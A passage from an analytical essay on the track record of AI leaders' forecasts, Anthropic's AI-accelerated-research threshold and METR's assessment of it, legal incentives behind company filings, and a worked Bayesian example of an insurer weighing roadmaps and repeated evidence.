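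Todd has a stake in the result because he argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of artificial general intelligence by 2030. But he reports his own errors in both directions. For example, he now thinks his prediction of $225 billion of revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may be too high.

### Collections that count the misses

Leaders do much worse on a website that grades well-known predictions as hits or misses. In August 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) listed 12 predictions and had graded five. The only hit was a bet by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that AI would win gold at the mathematical olympiad by 2025. The misses were Amodei's prediction about code, Altman's about agents joining the workforce, Musk's about AI surpassing any human, and a 2016 remark by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton that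 people should stop training radiologists. The number of American radiologists rose by 17 percent between 2014 and 2023. In the September issue, still only one in five graded predictions was a hit.

Three misses by company leaders are weak evidence. Leaders who were right 60 percent of the time would still miss three predictions in a row about 6 percent of the time. The site also covers "the loudest" predictions, which are probably bolder than most, and uses AI models to check verdicts. The larger problem is that under a hit-or-miss rule, a prediction that comes true eight months late counts the same as one that never comes true, while under Todd's rule of thumb it counts as nearly right. Both sources find that the events leaders promised tend to come late, so they agree more than their headlines suggest.

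The 2026 edition of the annual State of AI Report graded ten of its predictions from the year before and found two hits, five partial hits and three misses. Its success rate was 20 percent if partial hits count as misses and 70 percent if they count as hits. Readers can recalculate the rate because the report publishes its misses, which AI companies rarely do for their leaders' predictions.

### Inside knowledge or optimism?

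Company leaders may have forecast rapid progress because they know more than other people. Their companies test models months before releasing them, and Altman presumably knew about Operator when he predicted agents 17 days before its launch. But leaders who want to attract investors and recruits might forecast rapid progress regardless of what they had seen, and their forecasts would still be nearly right if progress happened to be rapid.

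A good record in a period of fast progress can't show whether a leader is informed or just optimistic. Suppose an informed leader correctly predicts whether a year will be fast or slow 70 percent of the time, while an optimist always predicts a fast one. An observer who considers the two equally likely then sees a leader correctly predict a fast year. Because an optimist was certain to be right and an informed leader had only a 70 percent chance, the probability that the leader is informed falls from 50 to 41 percent. A correct prediction of a slow year would prove that the leader was not this kind of optimist.

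The direction of the errors gives some evidence even without a slow year. A well-informed, unbiased forecaster should predict events too early about as often as too late. By Todd's rule, leaders' predictions come true on time at best and a year late at worst, even though AI progressed faster during this period than almost everyone else expected. That pattern looks more like optimism. Amodei's prediction about code does too, since nobody had better access to Anthropic's figures, yet his estimate was less accurate than Redwood Research's.

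People who work in industry don't appear to share their leaders' views. Murphy and colleagues compared the answers of computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy experts to LEAP's questions. Of 408 comparisons, 32 showed a statistically significant difference, not far above the roughly 20 expected by chance. If unreleased models gave strong grounds for expecting rapid progress, people in industry should have forecast faster progress than the other groups did. But the test could easily have missed a difference. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), one survey included only 57 industry professionals. Few of them may have had access to the leading companies' newest models.

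Revenue is the clearest evidence that company leaders are not simply optimists, since they budget cautiously despite their bold claims in interviews. The growth rates that OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly planned for 2026, which Epoch AI cites, imply a combined annualized revenue of at most about $82 billion by the end of the year. That is below the $90 billion that superforecasters predicted, and the actual total had reached $105 billion by August, according to Epoch AI (2026). The companies underestimated revenue at least as badly as outsiders did, even though they could see their own sales and unreleased products.

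Better evidence would be fairly easy to collect. Leaders could answer LEAP's questions with probabilities and keep their answers sealed until the outcomes are known, so that the answers could not be used to impress investors or worry competitors. Researchers could then check whether a leader's forecasts change after the company finishes training a new model but before the public learns of it. Inside knowledge should help most with events a few months away and hardly at all with subjects such as unemployment or driverless cars, where AI companies know little that others don't. Optimism would instead make a leader's predictions too early on all of these subjects.

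Neither the tournament nor the survey gives a reason to trust someone's long-range forecasts because their short-range ones were accurate. In the tournament, accuracy on the questions with known outcomes was almost uncorrelated with beliefs about the risk of catastrophe by 2100. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected machines to outperform all workers by 2030 forecast about as accurately as those who expected it later. If most LEAP panelists come to agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists, the median expert expects that to happen in 2050. Several company leaders expect artificial general intelligence before 2030, and their record on six-month promises does little to show which date is more likely.

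## Weighing the evidence in a risk assessment

AI companies already make safety decisions based on forecasts. On November 10, 2026, Anthropic amended its IPO registration to state that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company as basing this on "what we expect from future models" rather than on what it had observed from current ones. Outsiders who assess AI risk have to make similar judgments with much less information.

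### Anthropic's threshold and METR's assessment

Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects as much progress in one year as it would otherwise make in two. Automated research must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration. A model that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost would also meet the threshold, but the company says its newest model does not seem close. The policy covers expected as well as observed progress partly because benchmarks show a speedup only after the research behind it is finished.

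Anthropic's public position moved a long way in about three months.

| Date in 2026 | Statement |
|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's public risk report: AI speeds up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| October 26 | Anthropic's first share filing: it may not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| November 2 | Amended filing: this has happened before, and Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold |
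| November 5 | METR: progress on well-specified tasks is about twice as fast as before |
| November 9 | Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2: this model has not met the threshold, though the assessment is uncertain |
| November 10 | Second amendment: Anthropic has met the threshold |

METR, which read a private version of the August report, thought the public one understated the acceleration. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration in the private version was a factor just below 2, and that the company said the overall factor might plausibly have exceeded 2. METR calculated that one of the report's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public wording was accurate, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean 1.3. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026)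 agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned toward thinking the models had not.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR spent 11 weeks on its own assessment, examining performance data, training compute, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewing about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analyzed, and drops to 1.4 times if other companies' models are included. METR also saw forecasts of future models' performance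 but could not share them because of Anthropic's redactions, so outsiders cannot check a decision that rests on those forecasts.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold on observed progress. She also estimates how much faster its researchers must be working. Progress comes from more computing power as well as better algorithms, so doubling its pace requires algorithms to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Improving algorithms takes both labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, speeding up algorithmic progress by a factor of *s* takes *s*² times as much labor, or about 4 to 9 times. Because new ideas get harder to find, she raises the figure to roughly 10.

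Cotra's estimate is sensitive to the assumption of equal weights. In general, labor must increase by a factor of *s*^(1/*a*), where *a* is labor's weight. For *s* = 2.5, that is about 4 times as much labor if *a* is 0.7, 6 times if it is 0.5, and 21 times if it is 0.3. Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which is close to her figure, but people have misjudged their own productivity before.

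Faster research makes models able to do a job sooner. A capability that was 20 months away at the old pace is 10 months away at double the pace, and between 7 and 18 months away across METR's range of speedups. But faster research is not evidence that anyone will let the models do the job unsupervised.

Anthropic can also change the threshold. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* page (2026) describes the safety policy as voluntary and shows that three new versions took effect between April 29 and July 8, 2026. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the changes since the previous report. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz expects AI companies to modify or ignore a threshold when a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. In November, however, Anthropic declared the threshold met before it had to.

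### What officials ask for

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, requires the developers that sign it to make regular forecasts. They must divide each serious risk into tiers and estimate when they will have a model that passes the highest tier any of their models has reached. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and may draw on surveys and pooled forecasts, but they must explain their assumptions and uncertainties. The Code also suggests using market analyses and forecasts of trends in computing power and algorithms to identify risks. Signatories give the EU's AI Office unredacted access to the framework that contains these estimates, so officials can later compare the estimates with what happened.

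These dated estimates are about what models will be able to do, so a developer can comply without predicting how many customers will stop approving its agents' actions.

The International AI Safety Report 2026, which Yoshua Bengio chaired and more than 100 experts helped to write, uses forecasts to describe three plausible futures for AI by 2030: progress could slow down, continue at its current rate, or speed up dramatically if AI accelerates AI research. This is sensible for a document that has to serve many governments, but a hospital or an insurer deciding whether to pay for preparations also needs to know how likely each future is.

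### Which company documents to trust

A company's statement is better evidence when a mistake would cost it more. On that basis, securities filings rank highest and interview remarks lowest.

| Document | Who checks it | Cost of a serious error |
|---|---|---|
| Interview remark | usually nobody | some embarrassment |
| Blog post | colleagues and communications staff | a public correction |
| System card or risk report | technical staff, sometimes outside evaluators | lost credibility, and possible fines in California |
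| Securities filing | lawyers, auditors and banks | lawsuits by investors |

Anthropic's statements about AI-written code roughly follow this order. The share it gave in a long, footnoted publication was lower and more carefully defined than the share the head of Claude Code gave in a post.

System cards and risk reports still contain weak evidence. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* criticizes a system card for reporting a staff survey without giving the question or how long people spent answering it. METR reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the company had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence from outside the report. Errors in these documents can now also lead to fines under a California law that took effect in January 2026. The law forbids large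 AI developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $1 million per violation, but exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

US securities law generally protects companies that make honest forecasts. Under the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, investors usually cannot win damages over a forward-looking statement, such as a projection or a plan, if the company identified it as forward-looking and added meaningful warnings. They also lose if they cannot prove the company knew the statement was false. Tesla was already listed when Elon Musk promised investors robotaxis in 2019, so it could use this protection.

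Congress excluded initial public offerings from the legal protection for forecasts, so Anthropic cannot rely on it for those in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Courts may still excuse a forecast that came with specific warnings, under the older "bespeaks caution" doctrine. People who buy the shares can sue over material errors of fact without proving that the company meant to deceive them. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact merely because it proves wrong, but that a company can be liable if leaving out facts makes the opinion misleading. Anthropic's judgment that it has met its threshold is at least partly an opinion.

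The threat of lawsuits makes filings more reliable about good news than about bad news. Investors sue over dangers that a company hid, and rarely over warnings that did not come true, so lawyers have a reason to add warnings. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that Anthropic's long list of risks to investors covers little of the risk to everyone else. The wording "may imminently meet" could have been a precaution of this kind, but "have met" is stronger evidence because it describes a decision the company has made. Courts have also allowed suits against companies that described a problem as merely possible after it had occurred. That gives any company a reason to make a change like Anthropic's on November 2, when it admitted that it had already missed an acceleration.

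A filing is also accurate only as of the day it is filed. In October, *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concluded that Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company but would not slow AI development unless the whole industry did. On November 30, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve future ones (*Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, The Straits Times, 2026). The company also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up (*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Eadicicco, 2026).

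Actions like these can be better evidence than any document, depending on how much the company gives up by taking them. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Fable 5 came out about four months apart, so a 14-day wait takes up roughly a ninth of such an interval. The wait is weak evidence that AI is speeding up research, because a company whose models were little help would lose almost nothing by waiting. The release pause is more convincing evidence that Anthropic is worried, because the company loses sales whether or not its models speed up research. Even so, a company that is short of computing power, as Anthropic was in the third quarter, gives up less by delaying a model than one with capacity to spare.

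### A worked example

Suppose an insurer is deciding whether to prepare for AI agents that pay companies' bills. It can reach a probability by defining the event, estimating when models will be able to do the task, adding time for adoption, and only then adjusting for commercial evidence. The probabilities below are invented to show the method.

The insurer defines the event this way: by the end of 2029, at least a tenth of US companies with 250 or more employees let an AI agent pay suppliers' invoices in normal operation, without a person approving each payment. A question in a national business survey could show whether this has happened. "Agents transform accounting" is too vague to check, and "a vendor sells a payment agent" would come true much too early to be useful to an insurer.

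To estimate when the capability will arrive, the insurer assumes that a clerk needs 30 minutes to check and pay a complicated invoice, and that companies will demand a 99.9 percent success rate. METR's latest estimate of the 50 percent time horizon is about 40 hours. If an agent is equally likely to fail at every moment, that corresponds to a 99.9 percent time horizon of about 3.5 minutes. Going from 3.5 to 30 minutes takes 3.1 doublings, or 11 months at the recent pace of one doubling every 3.6 months.

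Invoices in a real company are messier than test tasks. Ramez Naam compared test results with OpenAI's internal research work and found a 33-fold gap for the same models. If the gap is as large for paying invoices, models need another five doublings, or 18 months. The insurer considers that case, a case with no gap, and one in which real work is six times harder than the tests suggest.

Next, the insurer has to allow for the time adoption takes. Most British businesses that had adopted AI considered it for about a year first, and companies usually let an agent act without approval even later. The insurer therefore judges companies more likely to drop approval by the deadline if models are ready early.

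| How much harder real work is | Probability of this case | Capable after | Time left before the deadline | Chance of enough adoption in that time | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No harder | 25% | 11 months | 25 months | 55% | 13.75 points |
| 6 times | 50% | 21 months | 15 months | 30% | 15 points |
| 33 times | 25% | 29 months | 7 months | 5% | 1.25 points |

The contributions add up to 30 percent. Treating adoption as a separate stage is a simplification, because companies can negotiate contracts and run supervised pilots while the models are still improving. An insurer that knows of many such pilots should use higher numbers in the fifth column.

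The doubling time matters more than any other figure in the table. If it went back to seven months, models would need 22, 40 and 57 months in the three cases. Only the first would leave any time for adoption, and the total would fall to about 7 percent. METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has doubled in speed does not justify halving the 3.6-month figure to 1.8 months, because that figure comes from recent models and already includes at least some of the acceleration. Kinniment and colleagues warn that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure, which is another reason to use several cases instead of one date.

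Now a large accounting software company announces that its agent will pay invoices without approval from 2028. Suppose such a company would publish this roadmap 60 percent of the time if the event will happen and 40 percent of the time if it won't. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, which raises the estimate from 30 to 39 percent (odds of 0.43 to 1 become 0.64 to 1).

### Counting the same evidence twice

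A month later, an analyst firm forecasts rapid adoption of payment agents. If the analysts relied mainly on the roadmap, the insurer has learned very little. How much the forecast should change the insurer's estimate depends on how much more likely the forecast is if the event is coming than if it isn't, given that the roadmap already exists. Suppose analysts who have read the roadmap would publish a favorable forecast 84 percent of the time if the event is coming and 80 percent of the time if it isn't. The ratio is 0.84 / 0.80, or 1.05, and the estimate rises from 39 to 40 percent.

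If the insurer treated the report as independent evidence as strong as the roadmap, it would multiply the odds by 1.5 again and get a probability of 49 percent. Ten such reports would raise the probability to 97 percent, even though the only new fact would still be one company's plan.

Copies are often hard to recognize, because each writer adds some analysis. For example, information about Anthropic's acceleration appears in the August risk report, the share filings, METR's assessment, and the articles by Cotra, Brinsa, Lorica and Zinner, but it comes largely from the company's internal data. METR's assessment is much more valuable than a newspaper summary, because METR's access let it notice that the public report understated the result, but METR was still interpreting Anthropic's measurements. METR's time horizons are more independent because they come from tests it runs itself, though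 many of the models it tests are Anthropic's.

The simplest way to avoid counting the same evidence twice is to trace every claim back to whoever made the observation, and to adjust the estimate at most once for each observation. A new benchmark record that falls on the expected trend warrants no adjustment, because the insurer has already used that trend to estimate when the capability will arrive. A fund's decision to buy shares after reading the roadmap warrants hardly any adjustment.

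An action is stronger evidence when whoever takes it has separate information. Suppose a rival insurer, with its own claims data, starts covering losses from AI agents' payments at an ordinary price. If the rival is four times as likely to do this when the event is coming as when it isn't, the first insurer's estimate that the event is coming rises from 40 to 73 percent.

### How precise the estimate has to be

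Whether these differences matter depends on the decision. If preparing costs 1 and averts a loss of 20 when the event happens, preparing is worthwhile on average when the probability is above 1 in 20, or 5 percent. The insurer should then prepare at 30, 39 or 49 percent, and even at 7 percent, the figure for a doubling time of seven months, so it does not need to settle how much weight to give a roadmap.

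Now suppose the insurer could take a more expensive measure, rewriting all of its policies at a cost of 9 to avert the same loss of 20. The threshold is then 9 / 20, or 45 percent, and double counting leads to the wrong decision, because 40 percent is below the threshold and 49 percent is above it. In this case the insurer should pay for better evidence, for example by asking fifty of its customers whether they plan to drop approval.

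The loss of 20 has to be the average loss that preparation would avert if the event happened. For example, many companies might let agents pay bills, but a large loss might follow only one time in ten. If 20 is the size of that large loss, the average is 2, and the threshold for the cheap measure rises from 5 to 50 percent. If the preparation works only half the time, the threshold rises further. An assessor who multiplies the chance of autonomy by the worst imaginable loss will therefore prepare too often.

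Anthropic's threshold also shows why it can be sensible to act on an uncertain estimate. Mowshowitz gives the uncertainty range for METR's estimate as roughly 1.3 to 3. If Anthropic waited until even the low end of such a range reached 2, the central estimate would be about 3, and progress might already have been twice as fast as normal for many months. Acting earlier risks unnecessary precautions, but much of the response in the policy is closer monitoring and more security research, which would be useful even if the acceleration turned out to be smaller.

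### Do roadmaps deserve any weight?

Regulators, insurers and investors reward hype if they all raise their estimates whenever a company announces an agent. Companies will then announce more agents, and the announcements will become less informative. In the example, a roadmap had a ratio of 1.5 because companies would publish it 60 percent of the time if the event was coming and 40 percent of the time if it wasn't. If the second figure rose to 57 percent, the ratio would fall to 1.05, and the roadmap would raise a 30 percent estimate by only one percentage point.

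But companies know things that outsiders don't, and an assessor who ignores their plans loses that information. It is most useful when it is bad news for the company. Suppose the accounting software company quietly drops unsupervised payments from its next roadmap, and that this is half as likely if the event is coming as if it isn't. The estimate should fall from 39 to 24 percent. Few companies would exaggerate in that direction, so the dropped plan deserves more attention than the original promise.

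Hype is also less dangerous in a risk assessment than in an investment decision. An investor who believes an unfounded roadmap gives the company money, while an insurer who believes it may raise the company's premiums and a regulator may write new rules for it. The company still has reason to exaggerate, because the same announcement reaches all of them, but it gains little from making insurers and regulators more cautious. When preparation takes few resources and the possible loss is large, a false alarm also does much less harm than a missed warning.

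On balance, roadmaps should get a small weight with a fixed limit. The insurer could decide in advance that a company's statements about its future products, together with any reports and articles that repeat them, can multiply the odds by at most 1.5. It could then publish both figures, 30 percent without company statements and 39 percent with them, so that anyone who distrusts roadmaps can use the lower one. If both figures are on the same side of the decision threshold, the decision is the same whichever one is used.

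Companies could give their roadmaps more weight as evidence by setting goals that people can check against results. Anthropic did this for one of its safety goals, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. In February 2026, it said that by January 1, 2027 it would have an internal method for finding ways around its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. The method was to be at least as good as the combined efforts of the outsiders it pays to do the same. Anthropic stated "moderate confidence" and explained how it would measure success. It finished on October 6, after 229 of the 316 days it had allowed, a delay ratio of 0.72. Anthropic graded itself, and the comparison it describes used only the safeguards against biological weapons. Readers can see that this is narrower than the original goal because that goal is still on the page.

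Outside evaluators can also obtain private information without relying on roadmaps. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposes a law requiring AI companies to accept embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic has begun working with some voluntarily. Embedded evaluators could check whether a company's internal forecasts match its public ones, which outsiders could not do in November. How much the public learns from them will depend on who controls the redactions.
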